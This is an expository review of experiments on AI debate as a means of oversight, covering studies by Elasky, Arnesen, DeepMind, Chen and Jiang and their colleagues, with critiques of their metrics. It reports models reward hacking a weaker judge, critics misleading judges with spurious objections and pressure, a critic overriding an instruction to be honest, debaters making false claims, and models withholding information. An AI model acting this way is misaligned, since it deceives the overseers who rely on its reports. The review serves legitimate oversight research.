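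Elasky and colleagues compare full debate with consultancy and count an improvement in five of the eight rows. Debate does less well against the harder baseline of showing the judge only the answer. It raised the score by 5 to 19 points in four rows, changed it by a point or less in three, and lowered it by 5 points in the last. In mathematics, consultancy, which lets the proposer defend its answer, lowered every judge's score below that baseline, and this accounts for part of debate's advantage over consultancy there. The gpt-oss judge scored 6 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than with the answer alone.

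One commenter objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced, and that consultancy pushes judges toward saying "correct". Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting plain accuracy, on which debate still beat consultancy in the same five rows, by about 11 points on the puzzles, 7.6 on code and between 2.5 and 5 in mathematics. They also calculated that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random verdicts in the same proportions as the judges' would account for only about 1 point of the 14-point difference in macro-F1.

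Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. The Qwen proposer's code was wrong in about 26% of cases. The published accuracy figures imply that, out of every 100 wrong programs, the judge rejected roughly 28 more after a debate than after a consultancy, while rejecting almost no more of the correct ones. However, a simpler prompt for the judge improved consultancy's results and reduced debate's lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

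### When a critic is worth having

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic writes instead of just summarizing it. The two pairings that failed on code met neither condition. Their critics could tell right answers from wrong ones only about as well as a judge that saw just the answer. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

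*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* both report mixed results from debate with AI judges, and both cite this work as Elasky et al. (2026). They cite only the first condition, as a finding that debate helps only when the critic or the debaters classify answers better than the judge. This overstates the evidence, and the researchers themselves call the rule a hypothesis. The original comparison had five pairings, and the pairings that failed one condition also failed the other and used less capable models.

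Their later results cast doubt on the second condition. Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because the questions that a good critic gets wrong tend to be hard. But in the pairings where debate helped on code and puzzles, the judge's score also came within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if the judge adopted the critic's opinion. They conclude that much of the time the judge is probably accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, even though it was prompted to verify the solution itself.

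A developer could get nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly, but may want a separate judge because they don't trust the stronger model. A judge that follows an honest critic to the right answer would presumably also be misled by a dishonest one, and none of these critics was deceptive.

It is also debatable whether this counts as competition. The commenter who questioned the metric called the setup a "scaffolded grader" because the critic is free to agree. In the pairings where debate helped on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so the benefit came almost entirely from a capable model's second opinion rather than from the argument that followed.

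### Training debaters to win

All the debaters described so far were prompted to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained theirs to win, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters were based on Llama 3 8B, a small model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. They debated questions about short stories, and the judge could see only quotations from the stories that software had checked.

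Arnesen and colleagues trained a model by having it debate copies of itself. At each of its turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge then stated how confident it was in the model's side, and training made the model more likely to give the speech that led to higher confidence. This procedure never uses the correct answer, but it needs a judge with sensible confidence levels, so the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 Turbo had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

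Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate, and its win rate against an average opponent from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. They also trained consultants, which argue without an opponent. The consultants became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. This is the clearest evidence that practice at persuading a judge can make models more useful to that judge, but only when they argue against an opponent.

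They also compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, averaging over all stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, scored separately | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points, and 7 of those points appeared even when neither side saw the other's arguments. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, were as accurate as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to be the main reason debate works.

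By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant. Competition seems to have pushed the debaters to disclose more checked evidence, which fits the economists' disclosure games better than cheap talk. The result may therefore not carry over to tasks where the judge has already seen all the evidence.

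The debaters' new skills transferred to GPT-4o, a judge that was not used in training. Their win rates under GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what convinces the original judge in particular.

### Debate as a source of rewards

The debaters in that experiment always had an assigned side. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Google DeepMind researchers instead used debate to train a model to find the answers itself. One model, roughly in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles. As Alice it solves a competition mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticizes the solution. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. It votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If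 six of the votes are yes, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

In the baseline, ordinary AI feedback, the judge reads Alice's solution without any critique. The researchers know the correct answers but use them only to measure what happens. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy reached a peak and then fell. Alice was learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems. With Bob, accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed close to its peak. The peaks also differed:

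| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). That percentage is imprecise, partly because the researchers ran the training on correct answers only once. They also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as statistically independent, which makes the results seem more certain than they are.

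The stability matters more than the 2 points, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against cannot see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. With ordinary AI feedback, training too long undoes much of the progress.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, ordinary AI feedback failed sooner. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice answer it helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with the critique alone. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies to critiques, but they did not train on the judge's labels. The DeepMind researchers also found no benefit from replies when they used the normal judge.

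In another test, the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and in the runs with the normal judge, Alice ended up about as accurate as before, whether or not Bob took part. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has been prompted to.

### Exploiting the judge

Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, and when Alice is given an opponent, Bob, he can become the one who exploits the judge. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, Bob soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. The DeepMind researchers had to limit Bob to 150 words, and they think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

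*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their debaters' answers became more accurate, but their critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Both studies found that training with a critic can improve the answers, but their results differ on whether the judge's verdicts stay reliable during training. The DeepMind researchers suggest that this difference is partly due to the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model had already nearly mastered, so they had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning.

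One version of Bob's prompt cast him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions, and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. By then he behaved the same under both prompts, because he was rewarded only when the judge ruled against Alice. Training that rewards winning may therefore override an instruction to cooperate, which matters for any protocol that relies on instructions to be honest.

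The DeepMind researchers accept this to some extent. In their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's lies are acceptable as long as Alice learns to answer correctly. They are less comfortable with his style of argument, which included many superficial attempts to pressure the judge.

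They also tried rewarding Bob for the truth. When they used the correct answers to train him to label solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change. Either way, a critic that can recognize an error can't necessarily convince the judge of it.

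### Right verdicts and wrong reasons

The experiments above scored whether a verdict or an answer was correct, but not whether the explanation named the actual error. An explanation can miss the error even when the verdict is correct, or name it even when the verdict is wrong.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use this point. A person reading those transcripts would have found a correct explanation, even though the study counts the debates as failures.

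The DeepMind experiment has the opposite problem, because Alice is rewarded only for her final answer. If she makes two mistakes that cancel out, the right verdict is to accept her solution, so a judge that rejects it because Bob correctly points out one of the mistakes gives the wrong verdict. The researchers note that this also makes judging harder, because a judge that finds a flaw still has to work out whether the final answer happens to be correct.

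The transcript reviews in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* come closest to examining the judge's reasons. They record whether the judge worked through the problem itself and whether it cited the debaters, but not whether its explanation matched what was wrong with the answer. All of these experiments would have counted Llama 2 70B's verdict on the problem about Marla's laps as a success, because the verdict was right even though the reason for it was false.

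## Experiments with AI judges and cooperating debaters

Two research teams have told debaters to help the judge instead of trying to win. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for errors in other models' responses, and Jiang and colleagues had pairs work through exam questions they disagreed on. Both teams report that cooperation beats competition by a wide margin. But Chen and colleagues use a score that rewards calling almost everything an error, and Jiang and colleagues' protocol leaves the judge with almost nothing to decide.

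### How collaborative debate works

Chen and colleagues' protocol, ColMAD, works as in the problem about Marla's laps. Two models check a response separately and debate it only if they disagree, and a judge gives the verdict. The models disagreed on about 25% to 40% of responses, depending on the pair.

At each turn, a debater picks two to four checks that could settle the question, such as whether the response breaks a particular requirement. It applies these checks to both sides in private notes, then writes the judge an argument that gives the results, quotations for the software to verify, the other side's strongest correct point, one way the argument might fail (the self-audit) and a confidence between 0 and 1.

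The debaters' prompt also includes the instruction to "converge to the best-supported conclusion", which can conflict with defending an assigned answer. A losing debater can at least report low confidence.

Besides using different instructions for the two versions, Chen and colleagues followed earlier studies in holding a competitive debate on every response, while collaborative debate skipped those on which both models had given the same answer. When the models agree, competitive debate requires one of them to argue for an answer it has just rejected. When Chen and colleagues let competitive debate skip these cases too, it did better, but it still scored below collaborative debate for every pair of models.

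### The tasks and the F2 score

The responses come from the ReaLMistake benchmark. Kamoi and colleagues designed its three tasks to elicit mistakes from strong models while requiring only high-school mathematics and facts found in Wikipedia, so that people could check the responses.

- The math task is the one that produced the word problem about Marla's laps.
- In fact verification, the model goes through a claim piece by piece and states whether the supplied evidence supports each piece.
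- In answerability classification, the model answers a factual question, or declares it unanswerable if the question contains a mistake. Kamoi and colleagues had GPT-4 plant such mistakes by changing a number, a noun or a modifier.

Most of the responses contain errors:

| Task | GPT-4 responses with errors | Llama 2 70B responses with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 62.1% of 140 | 80.0% of 160 |
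| Fact verification | 62.9% of 140 | 80.6% of 160 |
| Answerability | 62.1% of 140 | 81.2% of 160 |

In 2024, strong models missed most of these errors. When the June 2023 version of GPT-4 checked GPT-4's fact verification, everything it flagged was wrong, but it flagged only 6.8% of the wrong responses. Chen and colleagues therefore focus on the F2 score, which gives recall (the share of errors caught) more weight than precision (the share of flags that are right):

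F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

For example, the published scores imply that one competitive judge flagged 84 of GPT-4's 140 math responses and was right about 56 of them. Its precision was 56/84, or 66.7%. Since 87 of the 140 responses contain errors, its recall was 56/87, or 64.4%. F2 is then 5 × 0.667 × 0.644 / (4 × 0.667 + 0.644), or about 0.648, which Chen and colleagues report as 64.8.

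### The published results

The main results concern errors in GPT-4's responses. These are the average F2 scores over the three tasks when GPT-4o-mini debated Llama-3.1-70B and also served as the judge:

| Method | Single run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative debate | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| Competitive debate | 56.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.2 | 81.0 |
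| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 81.7 | 77.3 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points in the ten-run tests, which covered four pairings. It beat consensus-seeking debate by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, but the difference was statistically significant in every pairing.

The gains over a single model are less consistent. Chen and colleagues report gains of 2.6 and 2.1 points on "two comparable pairs", but both pairs consist of the same two models with their roles reversed. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral-Small, collaborative debate averaged 79.4, below the 81.0 that GPT-4o-mini averaged alone.

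Collaborative debate between two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9 when GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, compared with 82.2 for one copy working alone. With the much weaker Mistral-7B as the judge, the score fell to 74.4. This drop matters for scalable oversight, where the judge is supposed to be weaker than both debaters.

Any gain from debate also has to justify the extra computation. Chen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency, which takes the most common of one model's many answers. Collaborative debate used about 14,700 tokens per response, enough for 14 attempts by a single model, and scored higher than self-consistency with either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. Voting by both models leveled off at an F2 of about 82 and stayed below collaborative debate even with 28 calls. Kamoi and colleagues had likewise found that neither repeated attempts nor a majority vote among models improved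 error detection.

Changing the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Llama barely affected collaborative debate, whose score went from 86.3 to 86.2, but raised competitive debate's score from 56.4 to 80.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that collaboration produces balanced transcripts that any competent judge can evaluate. But part of the stability arises simply because the collaborative judge rules only on the minority of responses that the debaters disagree about, so most verdicts cannot change with the judge.

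The special features of the protocol seem to matter little. With Llama as the judge, removing the quotation checks lowered the average F2 from 86.20 to 86.15, and also removing the stated confidence and the self-audit lowered it to 85.58. On the answerability task, the score rose as Chen and colleagues removed these features. The checks do not explain the protocol's lead over competitive debate, though they may still make a transcript more trustworthy for a human reader.

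Chen and colleagues also tried two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on other tasks. Collaboration didn't help on grade-school mathematics, where Qwen alone was right about 91% of the time. On a harder set of only 30 competition problems, collaboration with a budget of 16 calls solved six (20.0%), while Qwen alone solved four (13.3%). With smaller budgets, collaboration did worse than Qwen alone. In a safety test, at most 0.3% of harmful requests succeeded under collaborative debate, compared with 10% to 32% with a single model. That test counts only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure whether the debaters also refused harmless ones.

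### Debate hacking in the transcripts

Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the other protocols did worse. In competitive debates, some debaters misrepresented the task's requirements or made exaggerated claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed". In consensus-seeking debates, the main problem was that debaters repeated each other almost word for word instead of checking the response themselves.

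An independent rater then assessed the claims made about contested responses. Collaborative debates had the largest share of supported claims and the most claims that settled the verdict on their own. Competitive debates had the largest share of contradicted claims. Consensus-seeking debaters settled their disagreements largely without regard to which of them was right. Collaboration reduced all three kinds of debate hacking but did not eliminate them, and some overconfident claims remained.

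Jiang and colleagues published a transcript that shows how a debater defends a hopeless position. The puzzle was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and the question asked for the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 defended 3/7 and gave a full solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o defended 6, the sum of the two 3s, but could not make 24 from it. Instead it offered 3 × 7 + 3, which uses only three of the numbers. Claude pointed this out in the fourth round, and in the fifth GPT-4o repeated the calculation and claimed that it used all the numbers.

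The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose 6 when it answered alone, but after reading the debate it identified the missing number and chose 3/7. So a debater's false claims don't always mislead the judge. This claim was easy to check, and the opponent had already exposed the problem.

### A detector that always answers "error"

A program that answered "error" every time without reading anything would have 100% recall on GPT-4's math responses. Its precision would be 62.1%, because that share of the responses contains errors. Its F2 would therefore be 5 × 0.621 / (4 × 0.621 + 1), or 89.1 on Chen and colleagues' scale. It would also score 89.4 on fact verification and 89.1 on answerability, for an average of 89.2.

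This is higher than the average of every model and every debate protocol in Chen and colleagues' main results, where the best score is collaborative debate's 86.3. On Llama 2's responses, which contain even more errors, the program scores 95.4 and the best collaborative pair 94.3. Human experts barely beat the program on GPT-4's responses, with an average of 89.4, and they score below it on two of the three tasks. (The paper's table shows the experts' average F1 and F2 the wrong way round.)

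Chen and colleagues don't report a baseline for a program that always answers "error". Kamoi and colleagues include a random baseline, which answers "error" only as often as errors occur, but it is much easier to beat. Its F1 is about 62 on GPT-4's responses, while the always-"error" program averages 76.8. Even on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, collaborative debate beat the always-"error" program with only one of the six pairings.

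Since the number of errors in each task is known, the published F1 and F2 scores together determine how many responses a judge flagged and how many of those flags were right. The table below shows the results for the math and answerability tasks combined. It leaves out fact verification, where the scores imply that a few responses were missing. All three debates are between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

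| Detector | Wrong responses flagged, of 174 | Correct responses flagged, of 106 | Right verdicts, of 280 | Average F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "error" | 174 | 106 | 174 | 89.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 165 | 90 | 181 | 86.7 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 160 | 87 | 179 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 153 | 83 | 176 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 121 | 32 | 195 | 70.9 |
| Competitive debate | 88 | 40 | 154 | 52.8 |

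DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave the most right verdicts but has the second-lowest F2. The program that reads nothing has the highest.

With collaborative debate, the judge flagged 95% of the wrong responses and 85% of the correct ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. With competitive debate, it flagged 51% and 38%, a gap of 13 points. The gap shows how well the judge tells wrong responses from correct ones. With these two models, collaboration made the judge much more likely to answer "error", which tends to raise the F2 score, but no better at telling the two kinds of response apart.

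This also weakens the comparison at equal compute. Asking a model the same question 14 times makes its answer more stable but does little to make it more likely to report an error. Collaborative debaters are told to look for whatever the other side missed, and a single broken requirement is enough for an "error" verdict. Some of debate's lead over repeated sampling may come from this difference.

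F2 is a reasonable metric when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. But if it is so much worse that flagging everything is the best policy, an overseer should check every response by hand and doesn't need a detector. A detector saves work only on the responses it clears. In the two tasks above, collaborative debate cleared 25 of 280 responses, and 9 of those 25 contained errors.

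Collaborative debate did better when the second debater was DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, collaborative debate flagged 84% of the wrong responses and 57% of the correct ones, a gap of 28 points. Competitive debate between the same models had a gap of only 10 points, so the collaborative judge was better at telling wrong responses from correct ones. But DeepSeek-R1 alone had a gap of 39 points, so an overseer could have distinguished them better by asking it directly.

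Chen and colleagues have therefore shown that collaborative debate misses fewer errors than competitive debate, but not that it is generally better at detecting them. A fair test would compare the methods when each flags the same share of responses. Using a dataset in which most responses are correct would also help, since a judge that flags nearly everything would then score badly.

### Letting the models settle the dispute

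Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem because their judge answers multiple-choice questions that each have exactly one right answer. The questions come from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). They kept 620 questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker.

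In disagreement resolution, each model looks for the crux by listing every point of conflict and stating which side has the stronger argument on it, or that neither does. It then decides whether to keep its answer.

These are the average accuracies over the two judges and three sets of questions:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM-4.6 and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
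| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

On average, debate did no better than flipping a coin between the two models' answers, which would be right half the time. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, model pair and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those 10.

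Jiang and colleagues write that the two interactive protocols generally outperform double consultancy. Their figures support this for disagreement resolution, which did better in nine of the 12 combinations, but not for debate, which did better in only four. In most combinations, letting the models attack each other made the transcript less useful to these judges than two separate explanations.

The comparison with the stronger consultant is less favorable. An overseer who always accepted the answer from Claude or Kimi would have been right 64.6% of the time, without any discussion or judge. The overseer would need to know which model is stronger on such questions, but a developer can often learn this from earlier tests.

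Jiang and colleagues partly address this objection with a second experiment. They dropped questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so always trusting the same model would give about 50% accuracy. Across the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution then averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%. The disagreement resolution result is the best evidence that the exchange does more than let the stronger model win, because the models moved toward the right answer more often than chance would predict.

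On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude was right on 63.6% of its disputes with GPT-4o, but disagreement resolution ended with the right answer in only about 38%, so Claude must often have given up a correct answer. GPT-4o changed its answer even more often, in 86% of the moves that Jiang and colleagues recorded. With double consultancy, where neither model could persuade the other to change its answer, the judges were right on 57% to 58% of the same questions.

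Jiang and colleagues also tried to influence the exchange directly by telling one model to be more agreeable or more resistant, or by having it send the most persuasive of several drafts. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7% and 71.4%, compared with 67.5% without these changes.

### What the judge adds

The judge's prompt says to override the models if their shared reasoning is unsound, but GPT-4o-mini overrode them only twice. It also settled the 12 disputes that were still open when the turns ran out, so it made its own decision in only 14 of 619 completed cases.

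The judge therefore adds almost no oversight here. This may be partly because it is instructed to rely on logical coherence instead of its knowledge of the subject. Two capable models that agree on a wrong answer will usually argue for it coherently.

The procedure can even remove useful information. Before the exchange, the overseer knows that two capable models disagree, which is a good reason to look more closely. Afterwards, the overseer sees them agree, although more than a third of the agreed answers on these questions were wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a false consensus could lead people to rely on AI too much. An overseer could guard against this by recording the original disagreement and sending such cases to a person even if the models later agree.

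Disagreement resolution lost its advantage over debate when the judges were stronger. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for GPT-4o and Claude, and ranked the three judges on each set of questions by how well they answered alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can extract useful information from the conflict itself.

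This fits the reasoning that disagreement resolution limits both the harm from a weak judge and the benefit of a strong one, but the evidence is limited. It covers only one pair of models, and the stronger of them, GPT-4, was released in 2023 and is far weaker than current models. The reversal does show that the choice between the two protocols depends on the judge, so an overseer would have to test the judge before choosing a protocol.

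### Doubts about the benefits of more agents

Other work questions whether exchanges between models achieve much. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with several ways of organizing a team, testing 260 configurations on six benchmarks with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. When a single agent's performance was above a certain level, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the configurations on two further benchmarks.

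Chen and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Collaboration didn't help Qwen on grade-school mathematics, which it had nearly mastered, but helped it solve two more of the harder problems at the largest budget. If the pattern extends to judging, the gains that both research teams found with older models may shrink as single models improve. But Kim and colleagues studied agents that use tools to carry out tasks, where one agent's mistake can spoil later steps. An earlier preprint of this work, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), notes that teams of agents improve steadily on tasks without such chains of steps, because voting corrects individual errors. Checking a single response is closer to that kind of task. Kim and colleagues call their threshold a practical rule for choosing a setup, not a universal principle.

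Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, examined whether models change their minds when they debate. Groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. At each turn, a model was instructed to seek common ground, instructed to challenge the other's position, or given no instruction about tone. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, compared with 10% to 19% when told to challenge. But their final answer to the survey question was the same as their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

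Jiang and colleagues' models, by contrast, ended nearly every dispute in agreement. But that study kept only questions on which the models disagreed, whereas Qian's models mostly agreed with each other from the start and had less reason to switch. Qian's models did change their answers when a challenge convinced them. After a reply that disagreed with them, models that then reported strong agreement switched in 55% to 100% of cases, although each group had at most 20 such turns.

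In a further test, Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the other. The other model disagreed far more often in its replies but changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Qian suggests that models with the same information rarely have anything new to exchange, and recommends giving them different information or tools. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether debate makes models more accurate.

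Chen and colleagues' results may also mean that instructions to cooperate or compete mostly change what debaters write and have little effect on what they would answer themselves. The judge sees only the writing, so its verdict can change even if neither debater has learned anything. An overseer who wants to know whether a debate uncovered new evidence should therefore also record the debaters' own answers before and after the debate.

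Telling models to cooperate may not be enough to make them share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on tasks in which they lost nothing by helping others and were told to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing helped. Chen, Jiang and their colleagues rely entirely on prompts to make debaters cooperate, so in their experiments a debater could leave out inconvenient evidence without being noticed unless the other debater supplied it.

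## Debate explanations compared with human annotations

Chen and colleagues claim that collaborative debate gives "more human-aligned explanations". They had a language model compare debate explanations with notes that human annotators wrote for the ReaLMistake benchmark. The current version of the paper also has a table of the kinds of error identified with each method. Chen and colleagues state that the work involved no human subjects, so "human-aligned" here means only that the explanations match the annotations, although the first version of the paper had a heading about faithfulness.

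Annotation match is still worth measuring because it could help show whether collaborative judges find more errors or merely answer "error" more often. A program that always answers "error" gets a higher F2 score than the debate protocols, but it would score zero on annotation match because it never names an error.

### How the annotators recorded errors

The annotators were 14 faculty members and graduate students. Kamoi and colleagues gave them nine pages of instructions and five difficult practice cases for each of the three tasks, then five more if they made major mistakes. This training took about two weeks. One annotator then assessed each response, and another verified the result. The work took about 90 hours, or six minutes per response.

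Annotators could answer "error", "no error" or "not sure". If they found an error, they explained it in their own words and marked which of four categories applied: faulty reasoning, failure to follow instructions, unfaithfulness to the supplied text, or wrong facts. They didn't have to explain a "no error" answer. Kamoi and colleagues removed the 3.8% of cases that were subjective or had errors outside the four categories. This tilts the benchmark toward errors that people can identify fairly objectively.

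The published parts of the instructions call for a detailed explanation but not a complete list of errors. This matters because many responses have several errors. The category figures imply that about a third of GPT-4's wrong math responses both broke an instruction and contained faulty reasoning.

One of the requirements about Marla's laps was that the problem include the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour", but Llama 2 wrote "She completes" instead. The annotators noted that the problem doesn't involve relative speed and includes unnecessary information, and that the solution miscalculates Marla's speed, but they didn't mention the phrase. An explanation that named only the missing phrase would be correct on a strict reading but wouldn't match the annotation.

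### How far the annotators agreed

To measure agreement, Kamoi and colleagues had experts judge 35 responses from each of six sets (GPT-4 and Llama 2 responses to three tasks) and compared their verdicts with the recorded ones. The average F1 was 95.7, but a program that always answers "error" would score about 83 because most of the responses contain errors.

Agreement was lower on GPT-4's responses, which Chen and colleagues used in their main results. The experts' average F1 on these responses was 92.0, and about one verdict in eight on the math word problems differed from the recorded one.

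These figures cover only the verdicts. Two people can both answer "error" about the Marla problem while one objects to the missing rounding and the other to the missing relative speed. Kamoi and colleagues didn't measure how often experts gave the same reasons, so there is no human score to compare with a debate protocol's. Matching 45% of the annotations would be poor for a protocol's explanations if a second expert matched 90%, but respectable if a second expert matched 55%.

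One could find out by having a second group of experts write explanations without seeing the first group's notes, then scoring those explanations the same way as the models'. Kamoi and colleagues suggest using several annotators per response in future work on ambiguous errors, but warn that this would be expensive.

### What counts as a match

The score also depends on how the comparison treats a partly correct explanation. One fact-verification item concerns Mick Adams, a former captain of the Widnes rugby league club. The claim was that he was born in Widnes and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. The evidence came from a BBC article that reports his death at 65 but not where he was born or died.

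GPT-4 wrote that the evidence confirmed the birthplace but not the place of death, and concluded that it was unclear whether the claim was supported. The annotators had three complaints:

- The line that GPT-4 cited doesn't mention that Adams was born in Widnes.
- The response doesn't mention his age at death.
- The conclusion should have been "not supported".

When Claude 3 Opus checked this response, it answered "error" because the conclusion should have been "not supported", which is the annotators' third complaint. But it also wrote that GPT-4 had correctly confirmed the birthplace, which contradicts their first complaint. Kamoi and colleagues classified this as a correct verdict with wrong reasoning. The explanation would match the annotators' if scoring required only one shared error, but not if it required full agreement.

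Long transcripts make this problem worse because they contain more claims that could match or contradict the annotation. In a debate, the two sides may also disagree about the error that the annotator named. The result then depends on whether the scorer reads the whole transcript or only the judge's explanation.

### The comparison by a language model

Chen and colleagues ran their comparison on two pairs of debaters, GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-70B with DeepSeek-R1. They report that explanations from collaborative debate matched the annotators' explanations more often than those from competitive debate, and they give the rates in a bar chart but not in the text. The text also doesn't name the scoring model or include its prompt, so it is unclear how the scorer treated partial matches like the one about Mick Adams.

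The first version describes the whole test in two sentences, without specifying whether the rate covers all wrong responses or only those the judge flagged. That choice could determine the result, as the next table suggests.

It is also unclear which explanations count as coming from collaborative debate. This protocol skips responses on which the two models already agree, so most responses have only the explanations that each model wrote on its own. If the comparison included these, much of the result credited to collaborative debate comes from models working alone. If it excluded them, a fair comparison would also have to exclude the same responses from competitive debate.

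### Which kinds of error each method named

The category table gives actual numbers, though only for math word problems and only for Llama-3.1-70B with DeepSeek-R1. It shows the percentage of the annotated errors in each category that each method identified:

| Kind of error | Collaborative debate | Competitive debate | DeepSeek-R1 alone | Llama-3.1-70B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific integer format | 44.1% | 38.2% | 38.2% | 17.6% |
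| Specific phrase requirement | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Problem ambiguous or unanswerable | 40.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Required content missing | 28.6% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Error in calculation | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

(The original has "phase" in the second row, which is presumably a misprint.)

Collaborative debate identified the annotators' errors at a higher rate than competitive debate in four of the five categories and tied in the other. It beat the single model, DeepSeek-R1, in only two categories and tied in three, although Chen and colleagues write that it identified errors at "consistently higher rates" than both alternatives.

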